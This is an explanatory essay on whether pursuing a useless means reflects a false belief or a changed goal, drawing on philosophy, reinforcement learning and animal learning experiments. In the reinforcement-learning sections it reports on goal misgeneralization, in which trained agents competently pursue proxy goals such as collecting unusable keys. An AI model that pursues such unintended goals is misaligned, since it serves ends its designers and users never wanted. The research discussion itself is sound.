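# Whether mistaken instrumental subgoals are belief errors or value errors

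## What are means, ends, beliefs and goals in a person and in a learning machine?

An instrumental subgoal is something an agent wants because the agent expects it to serve another goal. The subgoal is mistaken when it does nothing for that goal. An agent may pursue a mistaken subgoal because it believes something false about the world, or because it has come to want the means for its own sake. The two cases can look identical to an observer.

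Suppose Mara is collecting keys in a house full of locked chests. Each key opens one chest, and she wants to see what is inside them. She collects keys because she believes that locked chests remain. Now suppose Joel is collecting the keys instead. He started out as curious about the chests as Mara, but over the years he has come to like having keys, and he would take one even if it opened nothing. In both cases, a removal firm has already taken the last chest, but the collector doesn't know this and keeps picking up keys. When a neighbour mentions the removal, Mara stops. Joel believes the neighbour too, but he keeps collecting.

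### Ends and means

Seeing inside the chests is Mara's terminal goal, meaning she wants it for its own sake. Philosophers more often say "intrinsic" than "terminal", and they have an old way of finding where a chain of means stops, which is to keep asking why each thing is good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) gives the example of asking why it is good to help people in need. Someone might answer that it is good for their needs to be satisfied, and that this is good because it brings them pleasure. Asked why pleasure is good, the person may only be able to say that it just is. Mara's chain runs from keys to chests to what the chests contain, whereas Joel's now ends at keys.

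The encyclopedia's question is about what is good, whereas a terminal goal is whatever an agent wants for its own sake, even if it is worthless.

A person can want a thing both as an end and as a means. The same encyclopedia's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of a father who wants his child to do well for the child's sake, and also because he would lose sleep otherwise. Joel may have been in this mixed state for years, liking keys a little and also needing them for the chests. Other desires look instrumental but are not quite. If someone wants to be civil and therefore does not shout at a drunk under the window, the restraint is itself an instance of civility rather than a way to bring it about later.

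Philosophers find it fairly easy to explain how a merely instrumental desire arises. A person wants some end, comes to believe that a certain means would make it more likely, and so wants the means. In a rational person, other things being equal, the new desire is stronger the more the person wants the end and the more useful the means appears. Mara's interest in keys should therefore vanish once she sees that they are useless, and it does. How people come to want new things for their own sake is far more controversial.

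### Belief errors, planning errors and value errors

A belief succeeds when it matches the world, and a desire succeeds when the world comes to match it. Philosophers call this difference "direction of fit". They dispute exactly what it amounts to, but it explains why the word "error" applies more easily to beliefs than to desires. A false belief is mistaken, but a desire isn't mistaken just because it goes unsatisfied.

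A belief error is a failure caused by a false belief about the world, including a false belief about what a means will bring about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) gives the example of a woman who wants a gin and tonic and is about to mix one from a bottle of petrol that she believes is gin. Her intention fits her desire and her belief, so she is coherent, but acting on it will not get her what she wants. Correcting her belief about the bottle would fix the error without changing her goal.

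Planning errors are easier to overlook. The agent's beliefs and goals are right, but it fails to work out what follows from them, or fails to act on it. The same encyclopedia entry describes a man who wants health more than anything else but, out of habit, intends to smoke. Way's short encyclopedia article, *Instrumental Rationality*, gives the related case of someone who decides to give up smoking and then takes no steps towards it. Mara could also make this kind of error. Suppose she has heard that the chests are gone and has no fondness for keys, but still reaches for one when she sees it on a shelf. An observer could not tell her apart from Joel, and telling her about the chests again would not help, because she already knows. So persistence despite good information is evidence of a changed goal, but not proof.

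A value error is a failure that comes from wanting the wrong thing for its own sake. Judging a goal wrong in this sense requires a standard other than the agent's present goals, since the agent may be doing everything right by those goals. The encyclopedia's extreme case is a madman who wants above all to start a nuclear war and knows which button will do it. He is coherent and has made no factual mistake. Anyone who says he has no reason to press the button must hold that some ends are worth having and others are not, regardless of what anybody desires.

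To study how means turn into ends, it is enough to compare the agent's present goal with either the goal a designer intended or the goal the agent held earlier. Joel has a value error by the second comparison, because he once wanted keys only to open the chests.

Comparing a person's goals with their earlier ones shows whether the goals have changed, but calling the change a fault takes a further judgement. A woman who took up the piano to please her parents and now plays because she loves it has departed from her earlier goal just as Joel has, yet hardly anyone would call that a failure. For a machine, the designer's intention is usually the more useful standard, because the machine may never have had the intended goal, which would leave no earlier self to compare it with. But designers can be vague about what they intended, which makes the verdict equally vague.

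### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Much of the technical work on this question comes from reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a machine learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* introduces its vocabulary using examples such as an office robot that gathers empty drink cans.

At each time step the robot is in some state, which in this simple version is just whether its battery is high or low. It chooses an action: search for cans, wait for somebody to bring one, or, when the battery is low, recharge. It then receives a numerical reward, which is 1 for each can and -3 if the battery runs flat and a person has to rescue the robot. The reward function is the rule that sets these numbers, and it defines how good each state or step is in itself. The robot's policy is the rule it uses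 to choose actions. In larger systems the policy is often a neural network.

The aim is to maximise reward over the long run. The designer sets a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1, which gives less weight to later rewards. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 on the next step counts in full, the same reward one step later counts as 0.9, and one step after that as 0.81. With γ at 0, the agent maximises only the next reward.

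The value function puts these pieces together. The value of a state s under a policy π is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it starts in s and follows π from then on:

v_π(s) = E_π[ R_{t+1} + γR_{t+2} + γ²R_{t+3} + … | S_t = s ]

Here S_t is the state at time t, the R terms are the rewards on the steps that follow, and E_π is the average over possible outcomes under that policy. In practice, an agent usually has to estimate the true values from experience.

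The robot gets zero reward for recharging, but recharging can still be the best action when the battery is low, because it lets the robot collect more cans later without risking the penalty. In the previous section's terms, collecting cans is the terminal goal and a charged battery is an instrumental subgoal. The subgoal affects the values even though it isn't part of the reward function.

The two key collectors fit the same scheme. Suppose a machine earns 1 for opening a chest and nothing for picking up a key. It starts next to a key, picks it up on the first step, walks to a chest on the second and opens it on the third. With γ at 0.9, the value of its starting state is 0.81. Without the chest, the correct value is zero. If picking up a key also earns 0.1, the value becomes 0.91 with the chest and 0.1 without it, so a machine that maximises this reward still has a reason to pick up keys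 in a house with no chest.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) sets up nearly this contrast in a simulated maze. Under the true goal, only chests earn reward, so keys have instrumental value but no intrinsic value. The paper compares this with a proxy goal that also rewards keys. A proxy reward is a specified or learned reward function that stands in for the true one and may differ from it. Where chests are plentiful and keys scarce, the two goals lead to roughly similar behaviour, although pursuing the proxy means picking up keys earlier than is best. Where keys are plentiful, maximising the proxy usually means taking long detours to collect every key within reach before opening the chests.

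During training, an algorithm adjusts the policy in response to reward. During deployment, people use the resulting policy, often under conditions that training did not include. A policy that earned high reward in training does not necessarily contain a copy of the reward function, since several different goals may have led to the same high score. In new conditions, a trained agent may competently pursue a goal other than the one it was rewarded for, which researchers call goal misgeneralization. For instance, the agents in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) went out of their way to collect keys they could not use.

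Whether such an agent wants anything depends on the theory of desire. According to the theory that the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on desire calls the most widely held, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes likely to bring it about, which does not require feelings. A rival theory identifies desires with whatever drives reward-based learning. The two theories seem to imply different desires for a machine that earned reward only for chests and now chases keys, because its dispositions point to keys while chests drove its learning. People usually identify a trained agent's goal by its dispositions, and this report uses "terminal goal" in that sense for machines, without any claim about experience.

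### Two senses of "value"

The word "value" can mislead newcomers because it has two meanings. In everyday speech, a person's values are what they care about, often for its own sake, and "value error" uses the word in that sense. The value in "value function" is an estimate of future reward, which makes it closer to a belief.

Van Roy's lecture notes *Reward Learning* (2025) assign a reward of 1 to a won chess position, −1 to a lost one and 0 to every other, assuming that the player cares only about the result. Protecting the queen then matters only insofar as it helps the player win. A position in which the player is a queen ahead has a reward of 0 but usually a value close to 1. If a program overrates its queen and refuses good sacrifices, its value function is wrong. This is a belief error, a bad forecast that more games could correct. If the programmer instead rewards the program for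 every piece it captures, it might learn to capture pieces even when doing so loses the game. The textbook chapter warns of this danger and advises rewarding a chess program only for winning. A program that comes to treat captures as an end in themselves has a value error relative to what the programmer wanted.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, use the same correspondence, with reward standing for terminal goals and value for instrumental ones. In their opening example, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream in front of an AI assistant. She may enjoy vegetables more, or she may dislike them but believe that they are good for her health. A helpful assistant should cook vegetables more often in the first case and look for a healthier ice cream in the second, but it cannot tell from her choice alone which case it is in. Marklund and Van Roy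 (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, write that the reward function expresses a person's goals, while expectations about future reward belong to the person's beliefs.

Although a value is closer to a belief, it is not simply one, because it depends on the reward function and the policy as well as on facts about the world. The textbook chapter has a small grid in which an agent moves at random and loses a point whenever it bumps into the edge. Leaving one square gives the agent 10 points, but the square's value is only 8.8 because the agent lands next to an edge and will probably bump into it. Leaving another gives 5 points, and that square has a value of 5.3. These values are correct for an agent that moves at random but would be wrong for one that avoided the edges. Similarly, a value function learned from a reward function that rewards keys will accurately rate keys highly.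 A high value on a useless thing can therefore come from a false forecast or from an accurate forecast of the wrong reward.

Whether the error lies in a belief or a goal affects how to repair it. New information can correct a false belief but may leave a changed goal intact. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that if an agent plans with a biased model of reward, a better model of how the world works may only lead it to pursue the wrong goal more competently.

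## Why is a mistaken choice of means usually put down to a false belief?

The classic argument for blaming the belief comes from *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of David Hume's eighteenth-century *Treatise of Human Nature*. Hume's larger aim was to show that reason alone never moves anyone to act and can never oppose a passion. He counted desires and aversions as passions, along with emotions such as anger and hope. His view of mistaken means follows from this limited view of reason.

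### Hume's argument

According to Hume, people want objects they expect to bring pleasure and avoid those they expect to bring pain. These feelings extend to the objects' causes and effects, which people discover by reasoning. A merchant, for example, adds up his accounts with someone to learn what sum will pay his debt. If he did not care about the debt or anything that followed from paying it, the arithmetic would not motivate him.

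Hume also thought that passions, unlike beliefs, do not represent anything. A belief is a kind of copy, and it is false if it fails to match the original. A passion such as anger, like being thirsty or over five feet tall, is not a copy of anything, so it cannot be false.

A passion can still go wrong through a judgement that comes with it. Someone may hope for or fear a thing that does not exist, or may choose means that will not achieve the end because they misjudge causes and effects. Even then, Hume says, the judgement is strictly what is unreasonable, not the passion. Mara's key collecting fits both descriptions, since she believes in chests that are gone and therefore expects the keys to open something.

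Hume then predicts that when people discover such a mistake, the passion will give way at once and without a struggle. Someone who wants a fruit because they expect it to taste excellent will stop wanting it once convinced that it does not. Likewise, someone who wills an action only as a means to some good will become indifferent to the action on learning that it does not produce that good. Later in the *Treatise*, when he asks whether moral distinctions come from reason, Hume returns to the fruit example and says that a person who makes this sort of mistake deserves pity more than blame.

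If only judgements can be unreasonable, ends cannot be. Hume accepted this even in extreme cases, writing that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger. This position is now called instrumentalism. Fehige's *Instrumentalism* defines it as the doctrine that our choice of means can be more or less rational but our ends cannot. An instrumentalist who sees someone pursue a useless means will naturally look for a false belief, because the person's ends cannot be criticised as irrational.

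Hume's position still allows for value errors, since he could agree that Joel's goal has changed but deny that the new goal is unreasonable.

### Gin and petrol

The example of the bottle of petrol comes from Bernard Williams's *Internal and external reasons*. Williams argued that a person has a reason to do something only if doing it would serve one of their motives. He counted loyalties, projects and patterns of emotion as motives, as well as desires. On the simplest theory of this kind, every desire gives a person a reason to do whatever would satisfy it.

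Williams rejected the simplest theory because of cases like that of a man who mistakes petrol for gin. It would be odd to say that the man has a reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it. Yet if he does drink it, his desire and his belief explain the action just as they would if the bottle held gin. Williams thought it would be a mistake to conclude from this that the man has a reason, because a theory of reasons should also cover what a person could correctly conclude by deliberating, and the man could not correctly conclude that he should drink petrol.

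So Williams added that a desire gives no reason for an action if the desire depends on a false belief, or if the person is wrong to think the action would help satisfy it. Both halves apply to the man with the bottle, depending on how we describe what he wants. He wants to drink what is in the bottle, but only because of his mistake. He also wants gin, and that desire isn't mistaken, but drinking from this bottle won't satisfy it. An observer who noted only the first desire might conclude that the man likes petrol. To see that he doesn't, the observer has to ask why he wants what is in the bottle.

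Williams says that someone may have no interest at all in a thing they need, and that it would be wrong to insist that this always comes from a false belief. But he also notices that people are reluctant to accept such cases. When a man refuses medicine and convincingly denies caring about his health, others may still say that he has a reason to take it, because they suspect that at some level he must want to be well. This reluctance probably helps explain why people look for a false belief first. They assume that the other person has an ordinary goal, so a mistake about the means seems the most likely explanation.

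### The argument as a formula

Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, can express the same argument in one line. Let m be a means and o one of its possible outcomes. U(o), the utility of the outcome, is a number for how much the agent wants it, and P(o | m) is how likely the agent thinks the outcome is if it takes the means. The worth of the means to the agent is then

V(m) = Σ_o P(o | m) × U(o)

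where Σ_o is an instruction to add up the results for all the outcomes. Suppose that the man with the bottle sees three possible outcomes of drinking from it. At first he is nearly sure that it contains gin, and then he smells it.

| Outcome | Utility | Probability before he smells it | Probability after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A pleasant drink | 10 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Nothing much happens | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
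| Poisoning | −100 | 0.01 | 0.9 |

Before he smells the bottle, drinking from it is worth 9.8 + 0 − 1 = 8.8 to him and leaving it alone is worth 0, so he pours. After he smells it, drinking is worth 0 + 0 − 90 = −90, so he puts the bottle down. He still wants a pleasant drink and dreads poisoning as much as he did before. The change in probabilities alone removes his desire to drink from the bottle.

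The false-belief explanation works because the table has no separate number for drinking from the bottle. The action's value comes entirely from what the man expects to follow. For Joel, having a key would need its own entry in the utility column. The formula does not show which column is at fault when an agent makes a bad choice. A man who knew that the bottle held petrol but strongly wanted to be poisoned would also pour himself a glass, and the smell would not put him off.

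Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and its risks, uses this formula in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007) to describe an idealised decision system. In his example, the system must decide whether to give penicillin to a sister with pneumonia. It assigns a utility of 1 to her survival and 0 to her death, and believes that she has a 0.9 chance of surviving with penicillin and a 0.3 chance without it. Giving penicillin is therefore worth 0.9 and withholding it 0.3. If the system swapped the two probabilities, it would withhold the drug, even though it still assigned the same utility to her survival. Yudkowsky concludes that, with the utility function fixed, instrumental values depend strictly on beliefs about facts.

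He compares utilities and expected utilities to two data types in a programming language that never converts one into the other automatically. Utilities belong to outcomes, and expected utilities belong to actions. In such a system, penicillin could never come to be valued for its own sake, however often it worked, because no step in the calculation turns an expected utility into a utility.

The simplest version of Yudkowsky's system has no subgoals, because every action leads directly to an outcome. Subgoals appear when the system represents chains of causes. If one state reliably leads to a goal, the system can save effort by first working out how to reach that state. Yudkowsky regards the state's value as a shortcut in the calculation, and a sensible planner drops the shortcut when it stops working. A driver who wants chocolate puts the car keys in a pocket, then takes them out again when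 the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate at the shop. Similarly, someone who wants to get into a car to drive it would not rip off the door with a steam shovel.

Yudkowsky presents the system as a deliberately simple sketch, too inefficient for real decisions. He also doubts that human brains keep the two kinds of value apart. The thoughts "we should ban guns" and "we should save lives" do not feel different in kind, even to someone who wants to ban guns only to save lives. The sketch therefore shows that an agent could have purely instrumental desires that always follow its beliefs. To find out whether a particular person or trained network is such an agent, one has to look at how it works or what it does.

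### Errors without a false belief

Even an agent built exactly on Yudkowsky's plan could choose the wrong means without having false beliefs about the world or the wrong goal, because the calculation it has to do may be too large. An agent with 5 options at each of 10 steps has 9,765,625 possible plans. Yudkowsky points out that people cope by ruling out whole groups of plans at once, such as every plan that begins with shooting oneself in the foot. A planner who does this may discard the best plan without looking at it.

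Such a planner does falsely believe that the plan it chose is the best one, but that belief results from its failure to work things out. The planner may already have every relevant fact about the world, in which case it needs more time or a better search method, not more information. That is a good reason to count miscalculation as a planning error.

Failing to act on what one knows is a more puzzling kind of planning error. Raz (2005), in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, imagines a woman who has decided to buy a certain car and knows that she cannot buy it without making an offer. When someone asks when she will make one, she replies that she never intends to. She still says that she is going to buy the car, though she is not missing any fact about cars or offers.

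Korsgaard (1997), in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, doubts that a follower of Hume can explain what is wrong with such a person. She notes that most philosophers agree that reason requires people to take the means to their ends, but have said little about where the requirement comes from. In a passage quoted in Sinhababu's *The Humean Theory of Practical Irrationality*, she objects that Hume equates a person's end with what the person wants most, and seems to judge that by what the person does. By that standard, the woman never had the end of buying the car. Nobody could fail to take the means to their end, because each apparent failure would only show that they had a different end.

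This objection is serious for anyone who infers goals from the behaviour of people or machines. If every action counts as proof of what the agent wants, planning errors are ruled out by definition, and many of them will be classed as value errors instead. A man who wants to give up smoking but lights a cigarette would be counted as preferring to smoke. To call him weak-willed instead, an observer needs other evidence of what he wants, such as his regret afterwards or the nicotine patches in his drawer.

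Sinhababu defends Hume's followers by separating the lasting strength of a desire from the force with which it pushes someone at a given moment. Seeing or vividly imagining a thing can give the desire for it more force than its lasting strength warrants. Suppose that a smoker's desire for health has a lasting strength of 10 and his desire for cigarettes has one of 4. If the smell of smoke triples the force of his desire for cigarettes to 12, he will smoke. He then acts irrationally, because he does not do what would best satisfy his desires at their lasting strengths. Hume's own text gives this defence some support, since he says that people often knowingly act against their interest and explains this as the victory of a violent passion over a calm one.

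Korsgaard concludes from this problem that there can be no requirement to take the means to our ends unless reason also requires us to have certain ends. But one can accept her objection to inferring ends from conduct without accepting this conclusion.

Jay Wallace, whose argument Raz discusses, tries to explain failures like the car buyer's by inconsistent beliefs. Wallace assumes that people can intend only what they believe to be possible, so the woman must believe she can buy the car. She also believes that she can buy it only if she intends to make an offer, and that she has no such intention. These three beliefs cannot all be true. If Wallace is right, many planning errors would involve a false belief, though the car buyer's would be about her own prospects and not about how cars are sold.

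Raz grants that the woman has the false belief, but he doesn't think it explains what is wrong with her. Believing that one can do the impossible is usually harmful because it leads to wasted effort. The woman makes no effort at all, so the belief does her very little harm. Raz concludes that the inconsistency is at most a symptom, and that the real fault is in how she moves, or fails to move, from deciding to acting. This seems right. Pointing out the inconsistency might get her to make an offer, but it would do so by prompting her to act on what she already knew.

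### Is failing to take the means a special kind of failure?

Raz also denies that instrumental rationality is a distinct kind of rationality. In his view, a person's reasons for taking a means come from the worth of what the means leads to, whether or not the person has adopted it as an end. A mother who cares only about her career still has a reason to buy food for her two-year-old, and a would-be murderer cannot give himself a reason to buy poison just by deciding to kill someone. The car buyer is irrational because part of her capacity to deliberate and act is not working properly, and Raz argues that people use the same capacity when they choose ends. A teacher, for example, may believe that she ought to care about teaching well and yet not care, or she may care and yet fail to write the detailed comments that she believes good teaching requires. Both are cases of weakness of will, but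 only the second concerns means. Chronic indecision can also stop people from adopting an end or from pursuing one.

Schroeder (2005), in *Instrumental Mythology*, replies that Raz's conclusion depends on the inadequately defended claim that having an end does not by itself give a person a reason to take the necessary means. Schroeder argues that this claim is hard to maintain given Raz's own view that a reason to do something is also a reason to take any available way of doing it. There is surely some reason to function properly as an agent, and taking the means to one's ends is one way to do so. It follows that people have some reason to take the means to whatever ends they have.

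That would apply to the would-be murderer too, which sounds wrong. Schroeder thinks it sounds wrong because people who hear that there is a reason to do something assume it is a fairly weighty one. He tells his readers that they have a reason to eat their cars. The claim seems false, then slightly less crazy once he explains that a car contains the recommended daily allowance of iron and that this is about as poor as reasons get. The murderer's reason to buy poison might be equally negligible. Schroeder also argues that his view explains a difference between two ways out of the car buyer's position. Making an offer would satisfy the demand that her decision puts on her, while giving up on the car would only let her escape it, much as someone escapes a promise when the other person releases them.

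Raz and Schroeder disagree mainly about where reasons come from, and on either view the car buyer has gone wrong without being misinformed about how to buy a car. *Instrumental Rationality: Not Dead Yet* (Sobel 2005) is more useful for distinguishing kinds of error. Sobel accepts that the same weakness can affect the choice of ends and the choice of means, but he thinks this is a reason to broaden the notion of instrumental rationality rather than abandon it. The broader notion would cover any failure to follow one's own view of what to do. Sobel calls these failures "executive" and contrasts them with "investigative" ones, in which the view itself is mistaken.

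One of his examples shows how a belief error and a planning error can cancel out. A woman believes that something valuable is in one place and something worthless in another, but she has them the wrong way round. Because she isn't paying attention to her own beliefs, she goes where she expects the worthless thing and finds the valuable one. A well-informed and careful person would have gone to the same place, so someone who looked only at the result would not suspect either error.

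### Where the argument stops

Hume predicts that a desire for a means will disappear because it is "only secondary" and rests on the supposition that the means will work, so his prediction applies only to desires of that kind. Williams's condition likewise covers desires that depend on a false belief. The man described in the table puts down the bottle because drinking from it has no utility of its own for him.

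In each case the desire has to depend on the belief when the belief changes, and it is not enough that the belief originally produced the desire. Joel, too, first wanted keys because he believed they would open chests, and if the neighbour had spoken to him in his first week, he would probably have stopped as readily as Mara. In Hume's example, the desire for the fruit still depends on the belief, and he gives no argument that desires which begin this way must remain so. People and animals sometimes go on wanting a means long after they have stopped expecting anything from it.

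Correcting the belief is therefore an obvious test of whether a desire still depends on it. If Joel still wants keys after he has understood the news and thought it through, and he is not just acting out of habit, then his wish for keys has become a passion in its own right. On Hume's account, nothing the neighbour could tell him about the chests would show that passion to be false.

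## How do people and animals come to want a means for its own sake?

The miser is the usual example of someone who wants a means for its own sake. In *Utilitarianism* (1863), the philosopher John Stuart Mill pointed out that money is originally no more desirable than a heap of shiny pebbles, because its worth lies entirely in what it will buy. Yet some people want to have money more than they want to use it, and their desire for it can keep growing while their desires for everything it might buy fade. If they wanted money only for what it buys, their desire for it would fade too.

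Mill explains the miser by association. Money accompanies the satisfaction of other desires so often that having it becomes pleasant in itself. He says much the same of power and fame, although these also bring some immediate pleasure. He also applies the explanation to virtue, which people first want because it leads to pleasure and protects them from pain. In each case the desire has changed. Mill doesn't suggest that the miser has forgotten what money is for or is wrong about what it buys.

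Mill's wording complicates this, because he writes that possessing money makes such a person happy, or that the person thinks it would. If the person wrongly thinks a bigger hoard would make him happy, he has a false belief about what a means will bring, and he might lose interest once he had the hoard and felt no better. If the hoard does make him happy, he has no such false belief to correct.

Mill argued that happiness, by which he meant pleasure and the absence of pain, is the only thing desirable as an end. Money is not itself a pleasure, so it is odd to call it part of anyone's happiness. It might be more accurate to say that the miser wants money as a means to the pleasure of having it. Mill would reply that finding a thing pleasant and desiring it for itself are two names for the same psychological fact. Either way, the miser no longer wants money for what it will buy, and learning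 that he will never spend it need not weaken his desire.

Mill thought life would be poor if people could enjoy only what they enjoyed from the start, so he did not regard coming to want a means for its own sake as a fault in general. He judged these acquired desires by their effects on other people, and thought that the love of money, power or fame often makes someone harmful to others, while the love of virtue makes them a blessing.

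### Motives that outlast their origins

In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, the psychologist Gordon Allport (1937) turned the miser's case into a general principle. Many psychologists of his time traced every adult motive back to a few instincts. They thought, for example, that the parental instinct drove both philanthropy and the collecting of bric-a-brac. Allport replied that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but stop depending on them, as a tree grows from a seed that no longer feeds it.

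One of his examples is a young mother who never wanted her child. She looks after him because she fears the neighbours and the law, and perhaps because she hopes for support in her old age. Over the years she comes to love him. Later he turns out to be a criminal who drains her savings, and the neighbours criticise her for indulging him, but she stands by him. A stale belief is unlikely to explain her loyalty, because she has seen each of her original reasons fail.

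Allport's example of the ex-sailor is less convincing. The man went to sea to earn a living, and he still longs for the sea now that he is a wealthy banker, although he must know that he doesn't need a sailor's wages. But he may have enjoyed the sea from his first voyage, in which case no means turned into an end. Allport's everyday cases cannot rule this out, because he describes types of people his readers would recognise and doesn't measure what any particular person wanted at the start.

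He also collected evidence from animals. Rats that had learned a habit when hungry often kept performing it when full. Other rats, trained to reach a goal by a long, difficult path, kept using it for a while after they had learned a short, easy one. Olson irritated rats' ears with collodion, a liquid that dries to a film, and the rats rubbed and cleaned them. A month after the experiment began, he could find no irritation under the microscope, but the rats were still making a great many cleaning movements.

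Allport seems too quick to treat these rats as examples of the same principle as the miser. A rat may clean a healthy ear without wanting to clean it or expecting relief, just as someone may reach for a light switch during a power cut.

The psychologist William McDougall had raised a related objection. If practice turned activities into motives, then walking and dressing, which adults have practised to perfection, should be among their strongest motives. Allport accepted the point and revised the principle to say that a skill drives behaviour only while it is incomplete. A child learning to walk will walk for the sake of walking, and a new driver feels an urge to master the car, but once the skill is automatic it merely serves other purposes. Interests in art, science or love last because nobody ever finishes with them. A hoard of money has no point of completion either. If Allport is right,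 the actions people perform most automatically are often ones they hardly want to perform, so habit and desire need separate explanations.

### Rules that become sacred

The sociologist Merton (1957) described a similar change among officials in *Social Theory and Social Structure*, in an essay first published in 1940. An organisation adopts rules to serve its purposes, and its officials then come to treat obedience to the rules as an end. Merton called this the displacement of goals, in which "an instrumental value becomes a terminal value".

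His example is Bernt Balchen, a Norwegian who piloted Admiral Byrd's flight over the South Pole. Balchen had declared in 1927 that he intended to become an American citizen. Citizenship required five years' continuous residence in the United States, and the naturalisation bureau ruled that the Antarctic expedition had broken his residence, even though he had travelled on a ship under the American flag, as a valued member of an American expedition, to a region that Americans claimed. The bureau said it had no authority to assume that the region was American soil.

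Merton thought that the desire had moved from the purpose to the rule. In his explanation, an organisation needs reliable staff, so it encourages a stronger devotion to duty than the work requires, much as an engineer designs a bridge to carry more than the expected load. Officials attach the extra devotion to the details of the rules.

The same essay gives two other explanations that need no new terminal goal. Officials depend on promotion by seniority, regular pay rises and pensions. An official who refuses to bend a rule because he might lose his pension still treats the rule as a means, but to his own end rather than the organisation's. Merton also borrows an example of chickens that have learned to come for food when a bell rings. One day the farmer rings the bell to gather them for slaughter. The chickens have an outdated belief, and an official who expects an old procedure to work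 in new conditions makes the same kind of mistake. Whoever handled Balchen's papers could have held an outdated belief, feared for his career, or valued the residence rule for its own sake, and the refusal would have looked the same in each case.

Merton adds that members of an organisation seldom fully realise how badly a rule serves its purpose. In the earlier *Social Structure and Anomie*, he described whole groups that forget their original purposes and keep up the prescribed conduct almost obsessively. People who have forgotten what a rule was for cannot notice that it has stopped working. If a reminder would make them drop the rule, they never came to value it for itself.

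### Rats that keep pressing the lever

Mill distinguished the will from desire and observed that people can also keep pursuing a means out of habit when they no longer want it, sometimes even against their deliberate preference. Mara would be acting from habit in this sense if she still reached for keys after hearing that the chests were gone, even though she neither believed the keys would help nor wanted to have them.

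Psychologists later studied habits in animals using outcome devaluation, in which an experimenter trains an animal to work for something, makes that thing worthless to it, and then checks whether it still does the work. *Choice and goal-directed behavior in preschool children* (Klossek, Yu and Dickinson, 2011) describes the early experiments. In 1981, Adams and Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet and also gave them a second food that did not depend on the lever. They then gave each rat an aversion to one of the two foods in a different place from the training. Such experiments commonly do this by making the animal feel sick after eating. During the test, the lever delivered nothing, so the rats could not learn from pressing it that it now led to something unpleasant. Rats with an aversion to the lever's food pressed significantly less than rats with an aversion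 to the other food. To do this, a rat had to connect what it knew about the lever with its new dislike of the food. Psychologists call such behaviour goal-directed.

The following year, Adams varied the amount of training, so that some rats made 100 rewarded presses before the devaluation and others made 500. Once their food had become unpleasant, the rats trained with 100 presses pressed less, but those trained with 500 pressed as much as rats whose food was still good.

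The usual interpretation is that these rats had formed a habit, so that the sight of the lever directly triggered the press. Another possibility is that they had come to like pressing the lever, as Joel came to like having keys. Both explanations predict that the rats will ignore the food's new value, so devaluing the food isn't enough to tell which is right. But a rat that wanted to press the lever should look for a new way to reach it if someone moved it or blocked the path, while a habit would give the rat no reason to do that.

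An outdated belief could also explain the rat's behavior. Adams suggested that after long exposure a rat remembers its reward mainly as something good and no longer as a food with a particular taste. The sickness would then change how the rat feels about the food without changing what it expects from the lever. Holland proposed something similar and added that rats working for several different foods would have to keep remembering the details of each.

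Kosaki and Dickinson tested this idea by giving two groups of rats long training with the same two foods. One group earned each food from its own lever. The other earned one food from a single lever and received the second free. If variety alone kept the memory detailed, both groups should have responded to the devaluation, but only the rats with two levers did.

Free food might still leave a vaguer memory than earned food, so Klossek and colleagues ran a version in which every participant earned both outcomes. They had 42 children aged three and four touch pictures of butterflies on a screen to play clips from two cartoons. Half saw two butterflies at a time and could choose between the cartoons, while the others saw one butterfly at a time. Both groups earned about ten clips of each cartoon. The experimenters then made one cartoon boring by showing its three clips five times each, and let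 the children touch either butterfly for a minute, with no clips playing. The children who had been able to choose during training preferred the butterfly for the fresher cartoon, but the others showed no such preference.

Poor memory of the cartoons is a weak explanation for this, since both groups had earned the same clips. The children without a choice also trained for 35 seconds less on average, so repetition cannot be the whole cause. One proposal is that an agent who responds steadily, with nothing else to do, rarely experiences what happens when it does not respond, and so loses track of how its action produces the outcome. On that view, the agent lacks a belief it needs and acts from habit instead.

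Long training does not always make animals insensitive to devaluation. Colwill and Rescorla, as described by Klossek and colleagues, found that rats with a choice between responses for different foods stayed sensitive after extensive training. In *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules* (2021), Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues gave rats long training in which food depended on the number of presses, including a version where every press produced food. The rats' pressing remained goal-directed, and this control even appeared to strengthen with time.

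In other experiments, a rat that keeps pressing has an outdated idea of how much it will enjoy the food. Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues, in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, trained hungry rats to press for pellets and then made them less hungry. This had no detectable effect on their pressing unless they had already eaten the pellets when not hungry. Rats without that experience had apparently never learned that the pellets are less rewarding on a full stomach. Someone who orders a large dessert before dinner and then doesn't want it has made a similar mistake. In both cases, experience of the outcome can correct the mistake.

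### Signals that keep their force

An animal can also respond to a signal that has never been paired directly with an important outcome, such as food or a shock. In second-order conditioning, an experimenter first pairs one signal with the outcome, then pairs a new signal with the first one and leaves the outcome out. The animal often begins to respond to the new signal as well. Pavlov, who discovered the effect in dogs, found it weak in most cases, but later researchers produced it reliably in many species.

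Rizley and Rescorla used this procedure in 1972 to find out what the animal had learned. They taught rats that a light meant a shock, then paired a tone with the light so that the rats came to fear the tone too. They then presented the light without the shock until the rats no longer feared it. The rats still feared the tone. If they had feared the tone because they expected the light, and feared the light because they expected a shock, they should have stopped fearing the tone once they no longer expected a shock after the light.

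This looks like a small model of what Mill had in mind. Importance passes from an outcome to a signal for it, then to a signal for that signal, where it can remain even after the first signal no longer predicts the outcome. But the rats' fear does not show that they had acquired a new terminal aversion. They may have stored a direct, mistaken forecast that the tone meant danger, or learned to freeze at the tone without expecting anything. The result shows only that the rats did not work through the whole chain each time. Even that does not always hold, since Rashotte, Griffin and Sisk found in 1977 that pigeons responded less to the second signal after the first stopped predicting the outcome.

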